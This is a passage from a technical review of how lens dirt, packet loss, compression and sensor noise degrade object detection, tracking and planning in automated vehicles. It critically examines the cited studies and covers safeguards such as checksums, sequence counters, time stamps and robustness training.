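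Some software repeats the last good frame instead. This keeps the frame rate steady, but the network then detects objects in their old positions with normal confidence. Suppose the car ahead is 30 metres away and the gap is closing at 10 metres a second. If one frame is repeated, a tracker that expects regular intervals calculates a closing speed of zero, then 20 metres a second when the next new frame arrives. If the image freezes for a full second, the measured distance is still 30 metres when the actual distance is 20.

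A delayed frame has a similar effect if the tracker treats it as current. It also disturbs sensor fusion. A car crossing at 50 kilometres an hour moves 1.4 metres in 100 milliseconds, so if the frame is delayed by that long, the car's pixels no longer match its lidar points.

In lidar data, a lost packet usually removes a range of directions. If a rotating lidar sends each scan in 64 packets, each packet covers 5.6 degrees, enough to contain a whole car 20 metres away. The gap looks like free space to the network, as an opaque stain does, but it usually lasts only until the next scan. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) tests a limited lidar field of view and gives temporary occlusion of the sensor as one cause.

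The length of a gap in lidar data also matters when a car uses lidar to estimate its own motion. *Does Online Gravity Estimation Matter?* (2026) compared a motion estimator that kept its estimate of gravity fixed with one that kept updating it. With one-second gaps every 20 seconds, the two differed little. With three-second gaps, the fixed design had about twice the error of the other in the vehicle tests. Shortening the lidar's range or narrowing its view did not have this effect, so results with poor scans cannot show how an estimator will perform when scans are missing. The experiment did not involve a perception network.

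### Compressed video

Compression reduces the load on a link, but it can make each lost packet more harmful. *Lost in Transmission* (Chang and Fu, 2022) describes how this happens with H.264, a widely used video format. H.264 stores a complete image only occasionally, as a keyframe. The frames in between contain only the differences from earlier ones. If part of a keyframe is lost, the decoder adds correct differences to a faulty image, so blocks and smears of colour move with the objects and can persist until the next keyframe.

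Suppose compression shrinks the video in the example to a fiftieth of its size, with one keyframe per second. A frame then needs about 44 packets. At a packet loss rate of 0.01%, and with the packets spread evenly over the frames, about 3.5% of frames contain an error, compared with 20% without compression. But a lost packet that would have removed half a row from one raw frame can now smear part of the image for up to a second.

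Compression removes detail even when every packet arrives. Berger (2021), in *A Structured Analysis of the Video Degradation Effects*, tested the effect on the detector YOLOv3 with 1,026 KITTI images, each containing one pedestrian. He compressed every image with four video encoders at 52 quality settings. The detector matched 68.8% of the labelled pedestrians in the original images and between 72.1% and 73.6% with each encoder's best setting. Very strong compression lowered its performance. The small improvement may partly reflect luck, because the best of 52 settings was picked on the same test images. Berger did not examine longer sequences, so the experiment does not measure how errors spread between frames.

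Training can adapt a detector to compression. Chan, Souvalioti and colleagues (2021), in *The data conundrum*, retrained a vehicle detector on video compressed with M-JPEG. This improved recall and precision by up to 4% compared with retraining on uncompressed video. M-JPEG usually needs more bandwidth than H.264, but it compresses each frame separately, so an error in one frame does not spread to the next.

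Compression reduces detection accuracy more when the image is already noisy. According to *Automotive DNN-Based Object Detection in the Presence of Lens Obstruction* (2025), detectors tolerated compression of up to 70 to 1 on clean data, but accuracy fell by 7 to 90% once noise was added. Retraining improved performance by up to 35%, but losses still reached up to 90% when noise affected more than 80% of the pixels. A compression setting that passes a test with clean images may therefore be unsuitable when the lens is dirty.

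### Chang and Fu's simulated links

The most detailed study of packet loss and video networks does not use vehicle data. Chang and Fu took up the subject after looking through 400 clips from Kinetics-400, a collection of human action videos, and finding what appeared to be transmission errors in some. They then streamed clips from seven datasets from a computer to itself over simulated internet connections, using UDP, which does not resend lost packets.

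The table shows the four main links and two of the results. Action recognition means choosing the right action for a whole clip. Its score is the accuracy, in per cent, of a network called TSN on Kinetics-400. PrDIMP follows one object through a video, and its tracking score measures how well its boxes overlap with the labels, on a scale up to 100.

| Link | Packet loss | Bandwidth (Mbit/s) | Queue (packets) | Action recognition | Tracking |
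| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nepal to India, Wi-Fi | 4.77% | 0.57 | 14 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| Mexico to California, mobile | 0 | 2.64 | 130 | 66.6 | 40.5 |
| Brazil to Colombia, mobile | 0 | 3.04 | 426 | 68.6 | 48.5 |
| Within India, wired | 0 | 100.42 | 173 | 69.4 | 62.0 |
| Undisturbed | – | – | – | 69.4 | 61.6 |

Two kinds of damage explain these results. Packet loss mainly caused blocks, smears and bands of colour, while low bandwidth cut frames from the end of the clip. On the worst link, the median clip length in one dataset fell from 4.17 seconds to 0.08. The undisturbed tracking score comes from video streamed over UDP without simulated disturbances. PrDIMP scored 70.5 on the original files, so streaming alone lowered its score by nine points.

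Chang and Fu isolated packet loss by varying it on an otherwise clean link. They also tested segmentation, in which a network outlines an object in every frame, and captioning, in which it describes the clip in a sentence. The four scores in the table measure different things, so they can be compared only within a column.

| Packet loss | Action recognition | Tracking | Segmentation | Captioning |
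| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 67.4 | 61.7 | 77.8 | 41.8 |
| 0.1% | 66.8 | 61.0 | 77.8 | 41.8 |
| 1% | 60.4 | 51.8 | 68.2 | 40.8 |
| 10% | 24.5 | 25.6 | 40.8 | 35.5 |
| 20% | 12.5 | 16.4 | 7.1 | 30.0 |

Of these tasks, tracking is the closest to what a vehicle does, and it clearly worsened when loss exceeded 0.1%. Captioning's score was the least affected, although 74.4% of the captions on the worst link differed from those for the original clips, compared with 48.6% on the undisturbed link.

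The segmentation results are much weaker evidence. Chang and Fu scored only the clips that remained readable after streaming over all the main links, which left a single clip, "parkour", in the segmentation dataset. The two mobile links also shortened it to less than 0.2 seconds, so the networks had to mark the object in only a few frames. Tracking looked better on shorter clips for a similar reason, and PrDIMP's score rose to 91.3 when Chang and Fu cut the clips to 0.2 seconds. A car can't benefit from shortened video, because it has to keep driving while images are missing.

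They also varied the queue size on a smaller action dataset. Accuracy was 64.8% with an unlimited queue, 60.0% with room for ten packets, 46.4% with five and 4.8% with one. The size of the simulated queue hardly mattered once it could absorb the usual bursts, but very short queues badly damaged the video.

Training on damaged clips helped little. It raised accuracy from 33.9% to 36.9% at 20% packet loss, but lowered it from 64.8% to 59.9% on undisturbed clips. Reducing the video to 144 rows before sending it worked better, since smaller frames need less bandwidth. Accuracy rose from 43.3% to 55.2% on the worst link, but fell to 61.5% on undisturbed clips. At this resolution, a vehicle would miss distant pedestrians, who are only a few pixels tall. A newer video format, H.265, lowered accuracy on the worst three links, although Chang and Fu used only its default settings.

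None of the figures can serve as an estimate for a car. The clips show sports, household actions and television scenes, and the worst link has less than a thousandth of the bandwidth of gigabit Ethernet. Errors spread through compressed video the same way in a vehicle, but how long they last depends on the video's keyframes, and how often they occur depends on the vehicle's network.

### Losses on race cars and between vehicles

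*er.autopilot 1.0* (Raji, Caporale and colleagues, 2023) gives a rare account of data loss inside a vehicle, in this case a driverless race car. The car had six cameras and three lidars and reached more than 270 kilometres an hour. Each lidar produced 20 scans a second, and the programs on the car's computer exchanged data through ROS 2 and DDS.

Another team with the same type of car lost much of its lidar data before it reached the detection network. According to *Fast and Modular Autonomy Software for Autonomous Racing Vehicles* (2024), the messaging software and the program that matched the scans lost many of them when the computer was under full load. The detection network received fewer than five sets of matched scans a second, often with gaps of over half a second, in which a car at 270 kilometres an hour travels more than 37 metres. The team had also reduced the bandwidth of its cameras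 because of network trouble, which led to badly cropped or poor-quality images. These images and a lack of training images from that track caused more false detections than expected.

Matching scans can multiply losses. If the software passes on a set only when all three scans are present, and each lidar independently loses 37% of its scans, 0.63³, or 25%, of the sets are complete. That alone would reduce 20 sets a second to five. The team did not publish loss rates for each lidar, so this is only a possible explanation for its figures.

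Research with lidar detection networks has concentrated on radio links between vehicles. In *VANET Meets Deep Learning*, Wang, Menkovski and colleagues (2019) removed points from KITTI scans and ran the VoxelNet detector on the rest. Removing up to 50% of the points lowered average precision for easy objects by only about 4 percentage points, from 83.7%. For hard objects, average precision fell from 67.2% to 31.9% when 90% of the points were removed. This apparent robustness depends on the assumption that the sender shuffles the points before transmission, so that each lost packet thins out the whole scan instead of emptying one sector. Wang and colleagues describe this as the least serious case.

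Vehicles can also send their detections instead of raw points. In *Deep Learning-based Cooperative LiDAR Sensing for Improved Vehicle Positioning*, Barbieri, Camajori Tedeschini and colleagues (2024) simulated 20 vehicles that detected poles with lidar and reported them to a central computer. The computer used the reports to improve its estimate of each vehicle's position. Without packet loss, the position error stayed below 0.99 metres in 95% of cases, compared with 6.36 metres for satellite positioning alone. Losing up to 10% of the messages had almost no effect, but accuracy fell sharply above that. Each vehicle lost messages independently, so when one vehicle's report was lost, others could often still report the same poles. The result is therefore weak evidence of how a detector would perform after losing part of its only lidar scan.

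*CooperScene* (2026) studied detection with data shared between vehicles by radio and found that packet loss and delay lowered accuracy even when the link had enough bandwidth. Both varied as vehicles moved and competed for the radio channel. *LR-V2X* (2026) tries to restore the missing data. In one of its examples with 90% packet loss, the network still detects a vehicle that a competing method misses. The paper notes that simple filling methods can leave holes or blurred patches that prevent accurate bounding boxes.

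For remote driving over 5G, delay can be as serious as loss. *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks* (2025) tested two common methods of streaming video from three cameras. The share of frames that took longer than the permitted 45 milliseconds to cross the network was 45% with one method and 48% with the other. A raw scan from a 64-beam lidar took about six seconds to cross the network. There seem to be no published measurements from 2025 or 2026 of how packet loss inside a road car affects its perception network.

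### Counters, checksums and time stamps

| Safeguard | Error it catches or prevents | Error that remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checksum | Changed bits | Missing or outdated data |
| Sequence counter | Missing, repeated or reordered packets | Changed bits |
| Time stamp | Late or repeated frames | Damage within a frame |
| Traffic scheduling | Overflow caused by planned traffic | Interference, slow software |
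| Retransmission | Isolated lost packets | Data that would arrive too late |

A checksum is a number that the sender calculates from the contents of a packet. The receiver repeats the calculation and compares the results. This requires the complete packet, according to the IEEE 802.3dm Task Force presentation. Ethernet discards a packet whose checksum is wrong, so interference in the cable results in packet loss. A switch can also damage data in its own memory and then calculate a valid checksum for the damaged packet. If the original sender adds a second checksum that switches don't recalculate, the final receiver can detect this damage.

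A checksum can't reveal a missing packet, so the sender also numbers its packets. Electronic Specifier's *Extending Ethernet to the Edge of software-defined vehicles* describes this for IEEE 1722, a standard for sending video over Ethernet. If packet 18 follows packet 16, the receiver can detect that 17 is missing or late. The counter in IEEE 1722 has 8 bits and starts again after 255. An overflow that discards exactly 256 packets in a row therefore leaves no gap in the numbers, although in the example it removes over a tenth of the image. The receiver can detect this loss by checking the total amount of data per frame.

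A receiver also can't use a counter to detect that the stream has stopped completely. For this reason, safety-related messages usually follow a regular schedule, according to a presentation by Turner and Walrand (2021). If a message is overdue, the receiver can report a fault without waiting for another packet.

When packets arrive in the wrong order, a receiver can lose whole frames if it treats every late packet as lost. In a simulated vehicle network, *A Framework for the Systematic Assessment of Anomaly Detectors* (2024) reordered packets from a front camera. All of them still arrived, and the longest delay rose only from 121 to 181 microseconds. A receiver that waited briefly before giving up on a packet would avoid this loss.

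A time stamp shows how old data is only if it records when the sensor took the measurement. If the receiver adds the time stamp on arrival, a frame that spent half a second in a queue appears new. Sensors and computers also need synchronised clocks, and IEEE 1722 relies on a separate timing protocol for this. With correct times, a tracker can calculate speed from the real interval between frames, and a fusion network can reject a camera image that is too old to match the lidar scan.

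*M-LIO* (2022) uses time stamps to handle missing data from several lidars. It keeps a separate queue for each sensor, matches lidar scans taken within 10 milliseconds of each other, and gradually discards unmatched messages. If one scan is missing, it passes on the others. This would prevent a matching program from throwing away two good scans because the third was lost, but any network that uses the result must work with an incomplete set.

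### Scheduling and retransmission

Preventing an overflow is better than detecting it afterwards. A simple way to prevent one is to make each camera pause between packets. In the example, a packet occupies the link for 11.2 microseconds, and a pause of the same length halves the camera's sending rate. The two cameras then use exactly the full capacity of the output, and the buffer hardly fills, but each frame takes 49.8 milliseconds to arrive instead of 24.9. *Pre-Shaping Bursty Transmissions under IEEE802.1Q as a Simple and Efficient QoS Mechanism* (2018) tested such pauses in an automotive case study and found that they greatly reduced delays for low-priority traffic. Unlike some other methods, this one does not need special hardware or synchronised clocks.

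Switches can also space out packets or release them at fixed times. In a presentation on vehicle networks, Budweiser and Migge (2024) point out that a link must be able to send each burst before the next one begins, which leaves some room to delay packets. But a badly chosen schedule can cause losses. The *TSN Switch Tuning Guide* explains that packets keep arriving while the switch waits for the next permitted time, and the queue overflows if the wait is too long. Giving the cameras priority over other traffic would not help in the example, because the two cameras would still compete with each other.

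Retransmission can repair a loss if the sender still has a copy of the packet and enough time remains. In the example, resending the missing 2.60 megabytes would take about 21 milliseconds and the output is idle for almost 38, so the repair is possible if the cameras do not send the replacements at the same instant again. A link with an average load of 95% would not have enough idle time. Turner, Engelmann and Walrand (2021) argue that retransmissions make it almost impossible to predict how much bandwidth a vehicle network needs, and that designers should prevent the overflow instead. For live video, a packet that arrives after the perception network has processed the frame is useless, and waiting for it delays the frames behind it.

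Some packets will still be lost, and the sequence counter shows exactly which ones. The software can then work out which pixels or lidar directions are missing, whereas a dirt detector has to estimate the affected area from the image. The software should pass this information on with the frame, much like a soiling mask. Developers can check this by deliberately deleting packets, a form of fault injection.

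## How a disturbed input becomes a wrong output

A perception network multiplies, adds and compares the numbers in a frame, whether or not a disturbance has changed them. Electronic noise is the easiest disturbance to follow through these steps, because every camera image contains some and known formulas describe its size.

### Noise from the image sensor

Light arrives as separate photons, and the number that reaches a pixel varies at random even if nothing in the scene changes. This photon noise follows a Poisson distribution. *Physics-Guided Rectified Flow for Low-light RAW Image Enhancement* (2025) describes it as unavoidable because it comes from the nature of light. If a pixel collects *μ* electrons on average, the count typically varies by √*μ*. The best possible signal-to-noise ratio is therefore √*μ*, according to *Impact of Power Supply Noise on Image Sensor Performance in Automotive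 Applications* (2020).

The sensor's circuits add read-out noise, which does not depend on the light. Suppose it is 4 electrons. By day, a pixel showing a grey wall collects 6,400 electrons with a photon noise of 80, so the read-out noise hardly matters. At night, the same pixel collects 64 electrons with a photon noise of 8, and the total noise is √(8² + 4²), or 8.9. The signal-to-noise ratio falls from 80 to 7. The camera amplifies the weak signal and the noise with it. If the wall has a brightness of 128 in both images, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, the noise is 1.6 steps by day and 18 at night.

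Defective pixels also stand out more in the dark. A hot pixel, which produces a signal even without light, is hard to see against a bright sky but can look like a distant lamp on a dark road. *Characterisation of CMOS Image Sensor Performance in Low Light Automotive Applications* (2020) adds that the dominant noise often comes from the circuitry around the sensor and from the rest of the vehicle, so a better sensor chip may bring little visible improvement.

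*The Impact of Noise and Brightness on Object Detection Methods* (Rodríguez-Rodríguez, López-Rubio and colleagues, 2024) tested eight detectors on 5,000 everyday photographs, which were progressively darkened and overlaid with noise. Gaussian noise did the most harm in the darkest images, where it was almost as large as the brightest pixel values. Salt-and-pepper noise, which resembles defective pixels, sharply reduced mAP beyond a certain amount, at almost any brightness. Even its mildest setting replaced 6% of the values in each colour, far more than in a working camera. The Gaussian noise went up to 22.5 steps in pixel value, whereas most commercial sensors have a read-out noise below one step. Gaussian noise that strong is plausible only after heavy amplification at night.

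### What one filter does with a disturbance

The first layer of a typical image network consists of small filters. A filter takes a block of 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, multiplies the 27 values by 27 weights *w* and adds up the products. It repeats this across the whole image.

If each value contains independent noise with standard deviation *σ*, the output noise has variance *σ²*·Σ*w²* and standard deviation *σ*·‖*w*‖, where ‖*w*‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. If all values instead shift by the same amount *δ*, the output shifts by *δ*·Σ*w*. The table compares a filter whose weights are all 0.1 with a vertical-edge filter whose weights are −0.1 in the left column, 0 in the middle and 0.1 on the right.

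| Disturbance of size 10 | All weights 0.1 | Edge filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent noise | about 5 | about 4 |
| Uniform shift | 27 | 0 |
| Shift in the right column only | 9 | 9 |

Independent noise partly cancels out in the sum, while a uniform shift adds up. Real noise lies between these cases because demosaicing mixes the values of neighbouring pixels, so their errors are no longer independent.

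The edge filter's weights add up to zero, so a film that brightens the whole block equally doesn't change its output. The border of a stain does, because only part of the block changes there. Dirt on a windscreen has a soft border, so its effect is weak at this stage. If the brightness falls by 60 steps over 60 pixels, the left and right columns differ by only 2 steps and the output is 1.8, less than the effect of the noise in the table. A black stripe from lost packets has a sharp border, and on a road with a brightness of 100, the same filter turned by 90 degrees produces an output of 90 there. Deeper layers combine larger areas at lower resolution, where even a soft-edged stain can produce false features that resemble an object's outline.

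### From the filters to a missing box

Most networks set negative filter outputs to zero before passing them on. On plain asphalt, the edge filter's output is 0 in a clean image. With noise, it varies around 0 with a standard deviation of about 4.2. Setting the negative values to zero raises the average from 0 to about 1.7 (0.4 × 4.2). The next layer therefore receives a faint edge signal from the entire road, and this signal adds up as a uniform shift would.

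Many networks also rescale each filter's output before this step, using its mean and spread in the training data. Suppose the filter with equal weights had a mean output of 150 and a spread of 20 in training. If dirt darkens the image by 10 steps, the mean output falls by 27, which is 1.35 times the spread. If the values follow a bell curve, the share above the training mean drops from half to 9%. The network sets the rest to zero, so the later layers receive a pattern that rarely or never occurred in training.

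The last layer calculates a score *z* for each possible object and converts it into a confidence, often with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). Suppose a nearby car has a score of 4 and a distant pedestrian 0.3, and a disturbance lowers both by 0.6. The car's confidence falls from 0.98 to 0.97, but the pedestrian's falls from 0.57 to 0.43. If the system accepts only detections with a confidence above 0.5, it now misses the pedestrian but still detects the car.

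Sometimes information is completely missing from the image, as when an opaque stain blocks the view. Noise also removes information, but less from large objects than from small ones. If a coat differs from the wall behind it by 5 brightness steps and each pixel has a noise of 18 steps, averaging over the 1,200 pixels of a nearby pedestrian reduces the noise to 18/√1,200, or about 0.5, and the person still stands out clearly. Over the 27 pixels of a distant pedestrian, the average noise is about 3.5, nearly as large as the contrast. Rodríguez-Rodríguez and colleagues also found small objects the hardest to detect, although the detectors struggled with them even in clean images.

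A network can fail even when the image contains enough information for a correct output. Abrecht and colleagues call a network brittle when a change to part of an image greatly alters the output but leaves the meaning of that part intact. In one of their examples, a network detects a monkey as a person after someone pastes a guitar onto the picture. Changes in lighting, weather or sensor noise can cause the same kind of failure.

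### Why confidence can stay high

Many networks calculate confidence by comparing the scores of the available classes. With scores of 6 for "car" and 3 for "truck", the usual formula, softmax, gives the car a confidence of e⁶/(e⁶ + e³), or 0.95. If dirt lowers the scores to 3 and 0, the confidence is still 0.95, because softmax depends only on the difference between the scores. The confidence value therefore doesn't show when the image supports neither answer well. Abrecht and colleagues warn against treating these values as the probability that the network is right for this reason.

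Developers can calibrate a network so that, for example, about 80% of the boxes with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. But this calibration gets worse on data unlike the training data, where it matters most. Confidence does sometimes fall as noise increases, as it should. It did in an example from Rodríguez-Rodríguez and colleagues, where a detector found a television at every noise level. But when a detector misses a pedestrian, it outputs neither a box nor a confidence, so the planner receives no measure of doubt about that part of the road.

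### Flickering detections and late braking

In a video, an object near the detection threshold can be detected in one frame and missed in the next. *Albireo* (2026), a system for detecting objects in video on small computers, calls this "detector flicker". If a system deletes an object after one miss, it has to treat the object as new when it detects it again. Because a new object often needs several detections before the system reports it, a miss in one frame then becomes a gap of several frames.

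Suppose a tracker needs three detections in a row to confirm a pedestrian. If the detector finds the person in every frame, confirmation takes three frames. If it finds the person in only half the frames, at random, confirmation takes 14 frames on average. At 30 frames a second, the 11 extra frames delay confirmation by 0.37 seconds.

This delay can keep a car from stopping in time. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 kilometres an hour when a pedestrian steps out 18 metres ahead. If the car starts braking after 0.3 seconds and slows by 8 metres per second every second, it stops about 1.8 metres short of the person. With the extra 0.37 seconds of delay, it hits the person at about 26 kilometres an hour.

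When an object goes undetected, a tracker can assume that it keeps moving as before. Albireo does this for at most two consecutive misses. In pilot tests, allowing five or eight misses lowered accuracy because boxes remained in places that the objects had already left.

Longer gaps are much harder to bridge. *Beyond Leaderboard Scores* (Wojcikiewicz and Paez-Granados, 2026) tested seven trackers on the same lidar detections of pedestrians, recorded by a robot on a university campus. SimpleTrack kept the correct person in the correct place throughout the first second of a gap in 45.4% of cases, the paper's own tracker in 37.0%, and the other five in less than 1%. A version that used the pedestrians' true identity and movement reached 86.8%, which suggests that most of the difficulty lies in predicting how people move.

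Part of the difference also comes from settings that make some trackers stop reporting a lost object almost immediately. Three of these trackers kept valid output through only about 0.2% of half-second gaps, but gave the returning pedestrian the original identity in 60 to 79% of cases. Recovering the identity helps the tracker after the gap, but a planner has no position for the pedestrian during it.

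The test was stricter than many driving situations require. It counted a prediction as a failure if the box overlap was below 0.3, which for a person half a metre wide means a sideways error of more than 27 centimetres. People on a campus also change direction more freely than most road users. Even so, a car that has lost sight of a pedestrian for a second cannot rely on the predicted position alone.

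### A driving model that explains its decisions

Some newer systems use a single large network to turn camera images into a planned path. *Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) tested one such model, Alpamayo R1, a 10-billion-parameter model that combines vision, language and action. The model outputs a path of 64 points covering the next 6.4 seconds and a short written explanation, such as that it is keeping its distance because a car is directly ahead.

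The model was run on 1,996 recorded driving scenes, first with the original images and then with eight artificial perturbations. The path error in the table is the average distance between the planned path and the one driven. An explanation counted as changed if even one word differed from the explanation for the original images.

| Images | Path error | Explanation changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 2.00 m | – |
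| Noise, *σ* = 10 | 2.01 m | 18.1% |
| Noise, *σ* = 30 | 2.07 m | 35.0% |
| Noise, *σ* = 50 | 2.16 m | 45.4% |
| Noise, *σ* = 70 | 2.30 m | 52.7% |
| 40% of original brightness | 2.06 m | 39.0% |
| 160% of original brightness | 2.06 m | 31.9% |
| Light fog | 2.06 m | 16.9% |
| Heavy fog | 2.09 m | 33.8% |

The average error rose by no more than 15%, but many individual paths changed considerably. When the explanation changed, the new path deviated from the clean-image path by 21.8 metres on average, compared with 4.1 metres when the explanation stayed the same. Priyadershi and Frtunikj therefore suggest that a changed explanation could serve as a warning. They count a deviation above 5 metres as unsafe and say it is enough to cross several lanes at motorway speed.

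By the paper's formula, each of these distances is the square root of the sum of the squared deviations at all 64 points. Dividing by √64 gives a typical deviation per point of 2.7 metres when the explanation changed and 0.5 metres when it did not. The 5-metre limit corresponds to only 0.6 metres per point. The averages support this reading, because two paths that are each about 2 metres from the real one on average can be at most about 4 metres apart, yet the mean deviation over all trials was about 10 metres. The link between explanations and paths remains, but most of the deviations called unsafe are probably smaller than the paper implies.

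A change in the explanation, used as an alarm, caught 65% of the deviations above the limit and gave false alarms in 10% of the other cases. Under the strongest noise, false alarms rose to 27%. A vehicle on the road has no clean copy of the image for comparison. Priyadershi and Frtunikj propose comparing explanations from successive frames instead, but have not tested this.

The wording of the explanations did not indicate that the images were poor. The model generated much the same description of a clear lane ahead from clean and disturbed images. In one case, the car ahead no longer appeared in the explanation, which included a statement that nothing needed attention.

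Some of the changes may come from the partly random way the model generates words rather than from the perturbations. Although the test used the same random seed each time, a tiny change in the input can lead to a different word and then a different sentence. Running the model on clean images with several seeds would show how often explanations change without any perturbation.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj also acknowledge that they tested only one model, added artificial perturbations to each frame independently, and did not let the planned path affect later images. The model also needed 8 to 15 seconds per frame on a powerful graphics processor, far too long for driving.

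### Training on disturbed data

The most direct remedy is to include disturbed data in training. For a single filter that should produce a target value *t* from the input *x*, the average squared error with noise is

*(w·x − t)² + σ²‖w‖²*

The first term is the error without noise, and the second comes from the noise formula above. Training keeps the second term small by favouring small weights spread over many pixels. The resulting filter averages out more noise but also blurs fine detail, which is one reason such training can lower the score on clean images.

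For lidar, *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) trained detectors on equal numbers of clean and corrupted scans. Average precision on corrupted scans rose in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset, detector and object class. The exception was PointRCNN's score for pedestrians in the ONCE dataset, which fell from 4.19 to 3.87, though both scores are too low to be useful. The method also orders the training data by how sensitive the detector is to each corruption, but this seems to add little. With the SECOND detector, the method scored 46.72 on ONCE, compared with 46.32 for a retraining baseline.

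How well training works also depends on how realistic the added disturbances are. *From Snow to Rain* (2026) uses pictures of traffic signs to compare simple image changes with snow and rain generated by a learned model. It argues that the learned model produces more realistic training images and can improve both accuracy and calibration. It also examines computing time, because some of these methods search for the most harmful version of each disturbance during training.

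### Restoring the image first

In *DriveGuard*, Papachristodoulou, Kyrkou and Theocharides (2021) built an early network for restoring vehicle camera images. They trained it on pairs of clean and damaged images. The damage included lines, blank regions and several kinds of noise. They left the segmentation network that processes the restored images unchanged, so one restoration network can serve several perception networks.

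The table shows how well the segmentation network labelled simulated street scenes after each treatment, averaged over five noise levels including none.

| Treatment | Pixels labelled correctly | IoU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median filter | 52.8% | 0.25 |
| Basic restoration network | 52.9% | 0.20 |
| Improved network, current frame only | 61.5% | 0.26 |
| Improved network, current and previous frame | 67.9% | 0.30 |

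The basic network was hardly better than a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of the pixels around it. Adding the previous frame helped most with blank regions, and in one image it restored a missing lane marking and road arrow. But the blank regions appeared at random positions, so the method suits brief losses better than dirt, which stays in place.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj tried six simple filters on Alpamayo R1, including smoothing and JPEG compression, and none brought a statistically significant improvement. Filtering reduced large path deviations by 9.8 metres but increased small ones by 7.9 metres. They conclude that a system should filter only badly disturbed images. Part of this pattern may be regression to the mean, because cases selected for unusually large deviations tend to deviate less in a second run even without filtering, and cases selected for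 small deviations tend to deviate more.

### What carries over to other disturbances

The error formula shows why success against one disturbance may not carry over to another. Training with noise reduces ‖*w*‖ but need not reduce Σ*w*. Among filters with the same sum, the one with equal weights has the smallest ‖*w*‖, and it passes on a uniform shift in full. Noise training could therefore leave a network just as sensitive to haze or a bright film on the lens. In practice, Volk and colleagues found that training with Gaussian noise helped detectors in real rain, while training with salt-and-pepper noise made one of them worse.

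Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *RESBev*, tested this directly on networks that use six cameras to map vehicles from above. Their added module predicts the network's internal features from the previous frame and the car's own motion. It then takes from the current, disturbed images only what fits this prediction. They trained it on fog, excessive brightness, lost frames and two kinds of adversarial attack, and tested it on five other disturbances as well. The table gives IoU in per cent, averaged over three severity levels:

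| Network | Clean | Disturbances used in training | Other disturbances |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSS | 33.0 | 10.0 | 9.2 |
| LSS with RESBev | 33.3 | 29.0 | 28.8 |
| BEVFormer | 46.7 | 23.4 | 24.6 |
| BEVFormer with RESBev | 47.0 | 38.8 | 39.5 |

The module appears to work as well on new disturbances as on familiar ones, but all the new ones except random noise are closely related to those in training. Darkness is the reverse of excessive brightness, snow lowers contrast much as fog does, a failed camera resembles a lost frame, and the third attack belongs to the same family as the other two.

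The scores are also surprisingly uniform. LSS with RESBev scored between 28.3 and 28.4 for fog, snow, noise, darkness, brightness, lost frames and failed cameras, even though the camera test blacked out up to four of the six views. Heavy reliance on the module's prediction from earlier frames may not explain this, because the score also hardly changed when Zhuo and colleagues disturbed 50 frames in a row, by which time an old prediction should be of little use. Until another group repeats the test, the scores are weak evidence that robustness carries over. A stricter test would exclude whole families of disturbances from training, for example by training without weather effects and then testing in fog and snow.

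## Describing and grading perturbations for tests

A test described only as "dirty lens, level 3" is hard to repeat because the label does not specify what the dirt was, which part of the image it covered, how much light it let through or whether it was still there in the next frame. If two studies disagree about the effect of dirt, a reader cannot tell from such labels whether they tested the same thing.

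### What a description has to contain

The table describes two perturbations from earlier examples. One is a stain 4 millimetres wide on a windscreen 50 millimetres in front of the camera's pupil, and the other is the loss of 100 packets in a burst. The camera records 15 frames a second at 1,920 × 1,080 pixels, with a view 50 degrees wide.

| Item | Insect stain | Burst of packet loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
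| Cause | Insect hits the windscreen | Data from two cameras overflows a switch |
| Affected part | Outer glass, in the path of the light | Data link, after a correct measurement |
| Visible effect | Opaque core with a dim, soft-edged ring | Black rows, or rows from an earlier frame |
| Strength | No light through the core, some through the ring | All data in the affected rows missing |
| Area | Patch 265 pixels wide, 2.7% of the image | Band 49 rows high, 4.5% of the image |
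| Duration | Until the glass is clean | One frame, or 67 milliseconds |
| Frequency | Depends on season, road and speed | One frame in 430, or one every 29 seconds |
| Links to other perturbations | Low sun adds scattered light, wiping may spread the stain | The other camera may lose data at the same moment |

Grading by area alone would rank the lost packets as worse than the stain, even though they affect a single frame and the stain hides the same direction for the rest of the drive. The stain's physical size and distance from the camera are also more useful to other testers than its width in pixels, because testers can use the size and distance to calculate the patch for their own camera.

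Frequency is the hardest item to fill in. The figure for packet loss is derived from an assumed average loss of 0.01%, which a developer can replace with a value measured on the vehicle's network. To find the frequency of insect stains, someone would have to count them on a fleet of cars over a whole year.

### Three ways to build the list

Examining a sensor part by part can show which perturbations need a description. In *RGB Cameras Failures and Their Effects in Autonomous Driving Applications*, Ceccarelli and Secci (2022) did this with failure mode and effects analysis, a standard method in reliability engineering. The analyst asks how each part can fail, what would cause the failure and what effect it would have. They divided the camera into lens, body, colour filter, image sensor and image processor, and found 26 types of failure, some of which rarely appear in driving datasets, such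 as the image processor skipping demosaicing.

The method normally ends with a ranking of the failures by probability and severity. Ceccarelli and Secci could not give credible ratings because there was no reference data. Their list also omits lost packets because the analysis stops at the camera's output.

To gauge the severity of the failures, Ceccarelli and Secci added them to KITTI images in 130 configurations and ran six car detectors on the images. Even 500 dead pixels lowered average precision by no more than 4 percentage points, from 88% to 84%. Lens flare lowered it from 89% to 57% for the most affected detector. Most of the scratches and dirt changed the result by less than 5%, but this does not prove that dirt is harmless because, as they point out, the effect depends on the picture of dirt they laid over the image.

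They also fed disturbed images to a driving network in a simulator. Some runs on straight roads succeeded even with completely black images, because the car kept going forward and nothing was in its way. Ranking perturbations by such runs would be misleading.

A second approach starts from everything that can distort the sensor's output, whether or not a part has failed. In *Analysis of Automotive Camera Sensor Noise Factors and Impact on Object Detection*, Li, Chan and colleagues (2022) extended an earlier analysis of lidar to cameras and classified 30 noise factors. They simulated two that are always present and independent of each other, obstruction of the view and distortion by the windscreen, each alone and both together. The loss in detection performance from the combination was not simply the sum of the two separate losses.

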